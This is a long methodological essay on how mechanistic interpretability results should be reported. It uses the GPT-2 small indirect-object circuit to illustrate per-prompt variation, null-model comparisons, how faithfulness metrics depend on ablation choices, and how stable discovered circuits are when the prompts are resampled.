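# Reporting interpretability results so that reviewers can check them: variation across test items, published test sets and null-model comparisons

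## What an interpretability result claims and what a reviewer can check

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers examine and alter the network's internal computations to try to work out which parts do what. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare this to reverse engineering an engine by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about each part and then testing that hypothesis.

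Papers often report a test's result as a single number, such as how much a component favours the right answer on average over a few hundred prompts. They print two or three of the prompts and don't report what the same procedure returns where there is nothing to find. This gives reviewers little to check, and peer review doesn't always compensate. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

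Reviewers can check an interpretability result more thoroughly if authors show the result for every test prompt, publish all the prompts, compare the result with what the method finds in a case that lacks the mechanism, and name the comparisons they did not run.

### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes such sentences. The task has become a standard test case.

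GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in 12 layers. The numbers it computes as it does this are its activations. They change with every input, while the network's weights are fixed after training. Each token has a running list of 768 activations, the residual stream, which the network's components read from and add to. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input.

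The network's final output is a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The usual measure of success on this task is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), which is positive when the right name scores higher. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the difference was positive on 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

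A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they could train a probe to predict, from the activations at the final "to", whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "decodability is not causality", so high accuracy would show that the information is present in those activations, but not that the network uses it.

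Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on the original prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on a near-copy with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John", and overwrites one activation, say the output of one attention head at the last token, with the saved value. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" moves back towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the size of the shift is the effect.

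Activations can also be copied the other way, from the altered run into the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the two directions test different things. Patching original values into the altered run shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching altered values into the original run shows which activations the behaviour needs. For example, restoring one head has no effect if two heads must work together, and breaking one has no effect if either is enough alone.

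A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task. To test such a proposal, researchers knock out the heads outside the circuit, for instance by replacing their outputs with averages over other prompts. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the remaining network reproduces the full network's behaviour.

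A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the output, for example to make the network answer "John" instead of "Mary". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original activations closely while keeping most features at zero. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, each with an automatically written label for what it seems to respond to. Newer methods, some of which train an auxiliary model to describe activations in words, still require somebody to choose test inputs and score the results. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) covers several of them.

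### From items to a claim

Researchers produce most findings through the same steps, whichever tool they use, and each step can go wrong. They choose a set of test inputs, called items, each of which is a prompt or, for patching, a pair of prompts. They measure an effect on each item, average the effects, and draw a claim about the network from the average.

Items usually come from templates, which are sentence frames that researchers fill with different names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, so their 100,000 prompts contain many combinations of names but few kinds of sentence. Patching results depend on the altered prompt as much as on the original. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these two finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any component that registers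 only that the answer is a country, since that is true of both prompts. They also warn that patching results don't show how the network handles prompts outside the set. Researchers may also drop items, perhaps the ones the network gets wrong, and a reader who sees only three sample prompts can't tell whether this happened.

The logit difference can rise because the logit for "Mary" went up or because the logit for "John" went down. In the altered run the network favours "John", so a patch that merely damages the network, pushing all its answers closer to equal, will look like progress towards "Mary". Probabilities are worse in one respect, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt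 could change the interpretability result.

Averaging discards the sign and size of the effect on each item, so two very different sets of measurements can have the same mean.

A positive mean effect for one head supports only the claim that, on these prompts, the head's output affects the choice between the two names. Researchers usually want to make a stronger claim, such as that the head copies names, which requires further experiments. A small effect is also hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads they had identified as copying the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same measurements equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this problem, called non-identifiability, as more fundamental than sampling error. Better reporting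 can reveal the problem but can't remove it.

### Two sets of ten items

Suppose that patching one head has an effect of 0.8 on five items and 1.2 on five others. On ten different items, the effect is 2.8 on four and −0.2 on six. The mean effect is 1.0 in both sets, so a paper that reported only means would report the same finding for each.

| Set | Effects | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Mean ± 2 standard errors |
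|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | five of 0.8, five of 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.87 to 1.13 |
| Split | four of 2.8, six of −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| Split, 1,000 items | 400 of 2.8, 600 of −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

In the even set, the head helps on every item by about the same amount. In the split set, it helps a lot on four items and slightly hurts on the other six. "This head promotes the correct name" is a fair description of the even set but is false for most items in the split set.

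The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the items differ from one another. Researchers calculate it by adding up the items' squared distances from the mean, dividing by n − 1, where n is the number of items, and taking the square root. The standard error, SD/√n, measures how far the mean would typically move if they drew a new set of items from the same source. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true mean, roughly the observed mean plus or minus two standard errors. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

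Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives a medical example in which blood sugar is measured in 36 people, with a mean of 106 mg/dL and an SD of 30. The standard error is 30/√36 = 5, so the confidence interval for the mean runs from 96 to 116, while most of the individual people lie between 46 and 166. A doctor who took the narrower range for the spread of patients would greatly underestimate how much they vary.

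The third row of the table shows how the same mistake can arise in interpretability. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error shrinks to 0.05 and the interval looks very secure, yet the effect still runs in the wrong direction on 600 of them. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* lists as a misconception the belief that the standard error measures variability, and notes that pharmacology journals are full of graphs that invite this misreading. Interpretability papers print the same kind of error bar. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), the bars are shorter for a task about months than for one about weekdays, which the paper attributes to having 1,584 measurements for months and 294 for weekdays. The shorter bars therefore don't show that results were more consistent across prompts.

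For the split set of ten, the choice of confidence interval formula determines whether the head appears to have any average effect. The two-standard-error rule gives 0.02 to 1.98, which just excludes zero. The t-distribution, a standard correction for small samples, replaces the 2 with 2.26 and gives −0.11 to 2.11, which includes zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

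Even a large sample can give a standard error that is too small if its items are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage, and found that the second kind could be more than three times as large. Prompts from one template are related in much the same way.

Printing the SD helps, but it doesn't show how the values are distributed. An SD of 1.55 could come from ten effects spread evenly or clustered in two groups. Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, constructed data sets with nearly identical means and standard errors. In one, every subject changed in the same direction; in another, there was no consistent change; a third seemed to contain responders and nonresponders. For small samples, they recommend plotting every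 point. Of the 703 physiology papers they reviewed, 85.6% had at least one bar graph and 13.4% had a plot of individual values.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report a real example of a split set in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the Mary and John kind, varying the names, the places and the object that changes hands. The model got 79.7% right overall, but that average hides a large difference between the prompts with "the keys" as the object and the rest. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

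They counted a prompt as correct only if the first word the network wrote was the right name. If the network continued "John gave the keys to" with "the", that would count as a failure, even if it ranked "Mary" well above "John". Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, which probably explains much of the gap between 79.7% and Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. The keys result may therefore reflect the scoring rule as much as any trouble with names. A reviewer can raise this question only because the results are reported by object.

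### Null models and baselines

A null model is a network, tool or direction that lacks the claimed mechanism but goes through the same analysis. It shows what the method returns when there is nothing to find. A baseline is another method applied to the same task, and it shows whether the new method does better. Papers often call both "baselines", so a reader has to check which comparison a paper made.

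Wang and colleagues used a null comparison to support their claim that three heads copy names. They applied each head's weights to the network's early representation of a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for those three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head. Without the comparison, the 95% would be hard to judge, because most heads might copy names.

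The choice of null model determines which explanations a comparison can rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several: a network of the same design with random weights, a network with only one block of weights randomised, shuffled labels, and a partly trained copy. A network with fully random weights differs from the trained one in almost every way, so beating it may prove little. A matched null is the same as the real case except for the property under test. For a steering vector, the matched null might be a random vector of the same length, since any sufficiently large change to the activations is likely to change the output somehow.

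A finding can clearly beat chance without improving on a baseline, as the study of the keys prompts shows. Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched an SAE's 24,576 features for ones that behaved differently on failed prompts. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 146 features passed, and the strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys". A classifier using the top 100 features predicted failure with a score of 0.927, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored 0.929 using the 768 raw activations without the SAE, so the SAE gave the researchers a feature with a readable name but did not improve prediction.

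A baseline can expose a weakness in a circuit in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out two classes of heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full network's mean logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the proposed circuit, so the extra heads did not improve faithfulness. Wang and colleagues justified including them with a harder test, which removed further heads from both the circuit and the full network and checked whether the two still agreed. The simpler circuit failed this test more easily, although a targeted search for bad cases found large disagreements for both circuits.

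### What each practice exposes

Showing the result for each item lets a reviewer see when the average describes few of the items. Ten dots on a plot are enough to distinguish a set whose items all score about the same from one whose scores split into high and low groups. Researchers already have these numbers from computing the mean, so the main drawback of reporting them is the space they take on the page.

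Publishing the whole stimulus set, including any excluded items and the rule for excluding them, lets reviewers spot findings that depend on which items the authors picked and regroup the items in ways the authors never considered. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released all 300 of their prompts and generated the set with five random seeds, including the original. Across the five runs, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature, which had looked like the main discovery, ranked first in only one.

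Comparing a result with a null model can show that the method would have produced it anyway. This comparison matters most once a paper makes a claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and requiring a matched null at every step of a search would be unreasonable.

Listing the comparisons that weren't run keeps readers from assuming that they were run and supported the result. If a paper on SAE features doesn't mention raw activations, the reader can't tell whether the authors tried them and may assume that the SAE was necessary. Wang and colleagues give a useful example under the heading "Missing validations and caveats", where they list checks they skipped for lack of time. One was to examine whether the weights of the heads they call duplicate token heads detect a repeated token. From this one-paragraph list, a reviewer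 can see which parts of the account rest mainly on where the heads attend and on patching.

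## A circuit in GPT-2 measured prompt by prompt

Researchers have retested the circuit for the Mary and John task many times, which makes it a good case for examining how results on individual prompts differ from the average. Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit finds the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes.

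| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
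| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if researchers knock out the name movers |

### How the circuit scored 87%

In the faithfulness test, Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads had no assigned role.

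To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its mean output over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Frank gave a drink to". Setting the output to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. The three-name prompts have the same grammar as the originals but never repeat a name, so the mean keeps the information that a name should come next without the information about which name to exclude.

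The circuit's mean logit difference is 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so the circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance. The 87% is a ratio of two averages, so a prompt on which the circuit exceeds the network by 2 cancels out one on which it falls short by 2.

### Scores for single prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full network's for each prompt separately. On a prompt that the network gets right, a score above 100% means that the circuit ranks "Mary" above "John" by a wider margin than the network does, and a negative score means that the circuit ranks "John" higher.

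The scores varied widely, even with a procedure close to the original one. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and several outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good mean. If the variance is high, researchers may have partly selected components whose errors happen to cancel out.

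They also varied the procedure and found that the score depended heavily on choices that papers often mention only in passing.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to remove | Heads (nodes) | Connections (edges) | Substantially higher |
| Replacement value | Mean over many prompts | Activation from one other prompt | Lower |
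| Where to remove | All positions except those the circuit uses | The same components at every position | Lower |
| Order of calculation | Average, then divide | Divide, then average | Substantially higher |

The first row matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Keeping a head keeps all its connections to other heads in the circuit, including some that aren't in the description, such as direct connections from the previous token heads to the name movers. The test therefore covered a larger circuit than the one they proposed. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit as described favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post that summarises their paper, gives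 an average close to 150%.

Replacing activations with ones from a single other prompt, known as resample ablation, gave lower scores than using means. The difference was statistically significant for removing heads (p = 0.00001) but not for removing connections. One likely reason is that an activation from a single prompt carries a particular wrong name, whereas a mean over many prompts carries no particular name. Scores also rose with the number of prompts in the mean. According to the blog post, only about four prompts were needed to reproduce the 87%.

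A reviewer of the original paper had already asked about the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues replied that the order made no difference because taking a mean is a linear operation. That is true of an average of differences but not of an average of ratios. The blog post gives an extreme counterexample in which the network's logit difference is 1 on about half the prompts and −1 on the rest, with an average of one billionth, while the circuit's is always 1. Averaging first gives a ratio of one billion, whereas dividing first gives ratios of 1 and −1, which average to roughly zero.

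Miller and colleagues didn't think there was a single correct procedure, because the replacement value partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. They illustrated this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection.

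These measurements date from 2024, but the choice of replacement value still changes which circuit looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many variants of the Mary and John circuit by swapping some of its connections for others without changing its size. They then compared pairs of variants and counted how often the one with the better usual score agreed less often with the full network's answers on unseen prompts. This happened in 6.1% of pairs under resample ablation, 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation. The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because they also used resampling to measure agreement on the unseen prompts. Still, the wrong rankings for about a quarter of pairs under mean ablation are a good reason to state the ablation next to the score.

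### The argument that the spread is harmless

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, accept that scores vary sharply between prompts but call this variation "largely benign". They argue that the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by small numbers. They are more concerned about how circuits vary when the data is redrawn or the prompts are reworded.

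Their main example is subject–verb agreement. GPT-2 small should follow "The keys from the cabinets" with a plural verb and "The key from the cabinets" with a singular one. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues take the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. The model's change is how much this quantity rises when the altered, singular prompt is replaced with the original, plural one. They measure the circuit's change in the same way, holding every connection outside the circuit at its value from the altered prompt. Then:

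faithfulness = circuit's change / model's change

unfaithfulness = |1 − faithfulness| = |model's change − circuit's change| / |model's change|

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and an unfaithfulness of 0. The numerator of the last expression is the gap between circuit and model, in the units of the original measurement. Here are two invented items:

| Item | Model's change | Circuit's change | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness | Gap |
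|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.22 | 11 | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The circuit does 20 times worse on item A than on item B when measured by unfaithfulness, but twice as badly on B as on A when measured by the gap. Item A's unfaithfulness score is so high because the model's output barely changes when the prompt does, so a moderate error is ten times the size of that change.

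The worst real case in their example was sample 78, a prompt of the "keys from the cabinets" type. A circuit of only 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 on this prompt. A larger circuit had an unfaithfulness of about 80, although adding connections should bring a circuit closer to the full network. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence while computing something different overall. As the circuit grows, it may match the model better in general but worse on that prompt.

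Unfaithfulness still varied greatly when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, so the spread is not explained by a shared circuit suiting some prompts better than others. At a target size of 826 connections, out of roughly 30,000 in GPT-2 small, sample 78 had an unfaithfulness score of about 20, while most prompts from the same template scored low.

To test the small-denominator explanation, they calculated Spearman rank correlations, which show whether prompts that rank high on one quantity also tend to rank high on another. To reduce noise, they scored each prompt by its worst unfaithfulness at the chosen circuit size or any larger size they tried. Unfaithfulness correlated negatively with the size of the model's change, so prompts that barely moved the model tended to have the worst scores. The gap correlated positively with the size of the model's change, so those same prompts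 tended to have smaller gaps. If the circuits had failed on those prompts, the gaps should have been large.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call selective contribution scaling. They score each connection by its estimated contribution to the model's change. The most important connections contribute considerably more on a prompt that moves the model a lot (a strong prompt) than on one that moves it a little (a weak prompt), while the contributions of minor connections grow much less. For example, if the circuit's connections contribute 0.70 and all the others 0.10 on a strong prompt, and 0.06 and 0.04 on a weak one, the circuit misses less on the weak prompt in absolute terms (0.04 against 0.10) but a much larger share of the total (40% against 12.5%). The correlations they report fit this account. On weak prompts, the contributions are spread over more connections, a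 circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of them, and unfaithfulness is higher.

They checked the correlations on three tasks, including the Mary and John task, in GPT-2 small and another small model, Pythia-160M. The signs were mostly the same, but many correlations were not statistically significant, which they attribute to templates on which nearly every prompt already scored well. One template that did not fit the pattern had only 11 prompts. On a task about comparing years, the gap first rose with the model's change and then fell. To account for this, they left out prompts in the top 30% of each template's range when calculating the correlation for the gap, but kept the prompts with the smallest model changes. They state this rule, so a reader can object to it.

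### What the explanation doesn't cover

The reply makes it hard to treat a score of 10,000% alone as evidence that a circuit has failed, but how much of the 2024 result the reply explains is less clear. Wu and colleagues studied circuits found by their own algorithm and divided by the change between two prompts, while Miller and colleagues studied the hand-built circuit and divided by the logit difference on a single prompt. Small denominators must occur in Miller and colleagues' measurements too, since the network gives the wrong name a higher logit on 0.7% of prompts and presumably gives the two names nearly equal logits on some others.

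But the gap between the circuit and the network can be large even when the denominator is small. A score of 30,000% could come from a network logit difference of 0.001 and a circuit difference of 0.3, in which case both have only a weak preference, if any. The same score could come from differences of 0.01 and 3. The circuit would then make "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John" on a prompt where the network makes them almost equally likely, which is a serious failure by most standards.

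Whether even a moderate gap is harmless depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If we assume for simplicity that contributions add up, then on item A the circuit's connections contribute 0.22 and the connections outside it contribute −0.20, leaving 0.02. The gap may not matter for explaining how the model chooses plural verbs, but the circuit can't explain why the model barely reacts to this prompt, because it omits the connections that cancel most of its effect.

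Extreme ratios also can't account for all of the spread. Miller and colleagues found an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers hardly affect this measure because it excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Selective contribution scaling might explain part of the spread, since it predicts somewhat worse scores for all weaker prompts, not only the weakest. Estimating how much it explains would require the two numbers behind each ratio.

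Tests that don't divide by the model's effect have had mixed results. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst, comparing each circuit's outputs with its full network's by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Mary and John circuit failed to behave like the network even on some ordinary prompts from its own task. This is good evidence that some of the circuit's failures are real, although a search for the worst cases doesn't show how common they are.

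Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit gave the same answer as the full network on 99.00% of 100 unseen prompts. This is reassuring about the circuit's choice of name, but the test is lenient because a circuit with a logit difference of 0.3 counts as agreeing with a network at 3.5. The two results are compatible if the circuit nearly always picks the same name as the network but sometimes prefers it much more or less strongly.

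### Averages that can hide errors

Wu and colleagues recommend scoring a set of prompts by dividing the sum of the circuit's changes by the sum of the model's changes. Wang and colleagues also averaged before dividing to get their 87%. This method weights each prompt in proportion to the model's change on it, so item A's huge ratio has little effect on the score. For items A and B together, faithfulness is 0.62/0.82 = 0.76, and unfaithfulness is 0.24. Averaging the two unfaithfulness scores would give 5.25, nearly all of it from item A. Wu and colleagues add that algorithms for finding circuits usually average contributions over prompts, so this score fits what the algorithms are designed to capture.

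The recommendation is sensible for a single summary number, but it again lets errors on different prompts cancel, which worried Miller and colleagues. The circuit is too high by 0.20 on item A and too low by 0.40 on item B, so the errors partly cancel. Adding the absolute errors instead gives 0.60/0.82 = 0.73, three times the unfaithfulness of 0.24. In the worst case, a circuit gets a perfect score by producing no change on one prompt and double the model's change on an equally strong one. The blog post's counterexample also shows that the total can be close to zero if the model prefers the wrong answer on enough prompts.

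### The columns and plots a reader needs

Readers can distinguish small denominators from real failures if authors publish the numerator and denominator for every prompt. For a test like that of Wang and colleagues, this requires a table with one row per prompt and columns for the full network's logit difference and the circuit's. The version that Wu and colleagues use also requires the value on the altered prompt, which is the same for the circuit and the model by construction. Each row should also identify the template and the order of the names, so that readers can check for the pattern Miller and colleagues found, in which scores were systematically higher when the name to be dropped came first in the sentence. Readers can calculate the gap, the ratio and any average they prefer from this table.

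The most useful plot is a scatter plot with the model's value on the horizontal axis, the circuit's value on the vertical axis and a diagonal line where the two are equal. A point's vertical distance from the line is the gap. Item A would sit near the left edge, a little above the line, while item B would sit further right and twice as far below it. If the values are logit differences, prompts on which the circuit and the model prefer different names fall in the upper left or lower right quarter of the plot. Wang and colleagues drew a similar plot for another test, but each point was an average over prompts after they had removed a particular set of heads.

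A second plot can show the gap against the size of the model's value. If large gaps appear at the left, where the model hardly reacts, the small-denominator explanation isn't enough for those prompts. Wu and colleagues plotted both unfaithfulness and the gap this way, so readers can assess their argument. The main display in the 2024 paper, a box plot of percentages, doesn't allow this check because each percentage combines the gap and the model's value. The plots in that paper also cut off the most extreme outliers, which are the prompts in dispute.

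Even a plot with every point on the diagonal would show only that the circuit's outputs match the model's. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box, and used an algorithm to find one circuit for both. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks, and the joint circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from one or both of them. The joint circuit therefore probably combined two separate mechanisms, which its faithfulness scores did not show.

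## Whether the same circuit is found when the prompts are resampled

Researchers use prompts both to choose which connections belong in a circuit and to test it, so a different set of prompts could produce a different circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, like the average height of a sample of people, and measure how much the circuit changes from one sample of prompts to the next.

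### How an algorithm picks the edges

Wang and colleagues assembled the Mary and John circuit by hand, but newer methods automate the search. A typical algorithm scores every edge on every item, averages each edge's scores over the items, and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

An edge's exact score on an item is the change in the output measure, such as the logit difference, when researchers patch only that edge. Scoring every edge in GPT-2 small this way therefore takes roughly 30,000 runs of the network per item. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the difference in activation between the original and altered prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation.

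The gradient at a single point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). EAP-IG averages the gradient over a series of blends of the two prompts. In their tests on six tasks, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

The cut-off can turn tiny changes in the averages into a very different circuit. Here is an invented example in which the algorithm keeps the top three edges:

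| Edge | Average on data set 1 | In circuit 1 | Average on data set 2 | In circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| Q | 0.31 | yes | 0.28 | no |
| R | 0.30 | yes | 0.29 | no |
| S | 0.29 | no | 0.31 | yes |
| T | 0.28 | no | 0.30 | yes |

No average changes by more than 0.03, but the two circuits share only edge P. Their Jaccard index (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) is 1/5 = 0.2.

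Changes of this size are expected. If edge Q's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across items, about half their mean, its averages on two separate sets of 100 items will typically differ by about 0.02. Méloux and colleagues found that exact scores for real edges have a standard deviation near half the mean. For the approximate scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. With that much variation, edge Q's two averages would typically differ by more than 0.04.

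Circuits also differ between samples of real prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran EAP on sets of Mary and John prompts that differed only in the names. The sets produced different circuits, which overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. One likely reason is that a larger circuit includes more of the many edges with small, similar scores.

The standard EAP-IG procedure has a further source of instability because it removes disconnected edges. If one connecting edge falls below the cut-off, the procedure can also remove other edges that depended on it.

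### How much the circuits changed

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks: the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement, and a task about years. In the last, the model reads a sentence like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should continue with a number above 42. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a larger and more recent model from Meta) and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions.

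They varied the data in three ways. They bootstrapped 100 data sets by drawing items at random from the original set with replacement, generated entirely new data sets, and paraphrased the prompts. They ran EAP-IG on each data set and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

| Model and task | Mean Jaccard, bootstrap | Mean Jaccard, fresh data sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.67 | 0.88 |
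| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, Mary and John | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, Mary and John | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Llama-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 |

The paraphrase mean of 0.799 excludes the agreement task. On the five other combinations in the table, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data sets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

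GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is less impressive because the circuit found on the original data had only one edge. Excluding that score, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings, such as the version of EAP or the value they patched in. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the group. For Llama-Instruct on the Mary and John task, the circuit from one setting had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the median circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one of the 14 edges that appeared in either.

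But both of those circuits were poor, giving a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. The bootstrap circuits for the two Llama models were also poor, with disagreement rates of 66% to 69% on the Mary and John task and 75% to 80% on the agreement task. For GPT-2 small, the rates were 11% and 8%. Much of the instability in the Llama results therefore comes from cases where the method failed to find a circuit worth reporting. The 0.67 for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task is a better guide to how stable a reasonably faithful circuit is, but it still implies that two 20-edge circuits would typically share only about 16 edges.

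### Whether the bootstrap exaggerates the problem

A bootstrap data set contains only about 63% of the original items, with repeats making up the rest. Despite the repeats, bootstrap averages vary around the original average by nearly the same amount as averages from fresh data sets of the same size vary around the true mean, which is why statisticians use the method. A circuit also depends on a cut-off, so the match may be less close for circuits than for averages. Still, repeated items alone seem unlikely to explain the drop in Llama's overlap on the Mary and John task from 0.86 to 0.39.

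The source of the prompts may explain more of the gap. For the Mary and John and years tasks, Méloux and colleagues used an existing data set from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov and made new prompts with separate generators. The bootstrap redrew items from the original data, while the fresh data sets presumably came from the generators. For Llama-Instruct on the Mary and John task, the circuit's disagreement with the model was 69% under the bootstrap and 22% on fresh data sets. It was also 69% on the original data before any resampling, so something about that data led to a bad circuit.

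The agreement task allows a fairer comparison because its prompts all seem to have come from one generator. On that task, the bootstrap lowered the overlap from 0.80 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.77 to 0.69 for Llama-Instruct. I think the bootstrap's own effect is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.23, the difference between the overall means, but two comparisons are weak evidence. A direct test would draw fresh data sets of the same size and from the same source as the bootstrapped one.

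### Whether a stable core survives

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally. In the invented example, edge P has about three times the score of any other edge and appears in both circuits. Weighting each edge by its average score raises the overlap from 0.2 to 0.43.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, gives evidence that real circuits can have a core of this kind. Parekh took graphs of the connections between learned features in two small language models, pruned each graph with several combinations of thresholds, and measured each edge's inclusion frequency, which is the proportion of combinations in which it survives. With nine combinations, the circuits for Gemma-2-2B had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33, but the edges that survived all nine carried 81% of the graph's total influence (the sum of the absolute edge weights). With 25 combinations, edges that always survived had about 70 times the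 average influence of edges that survived only once.

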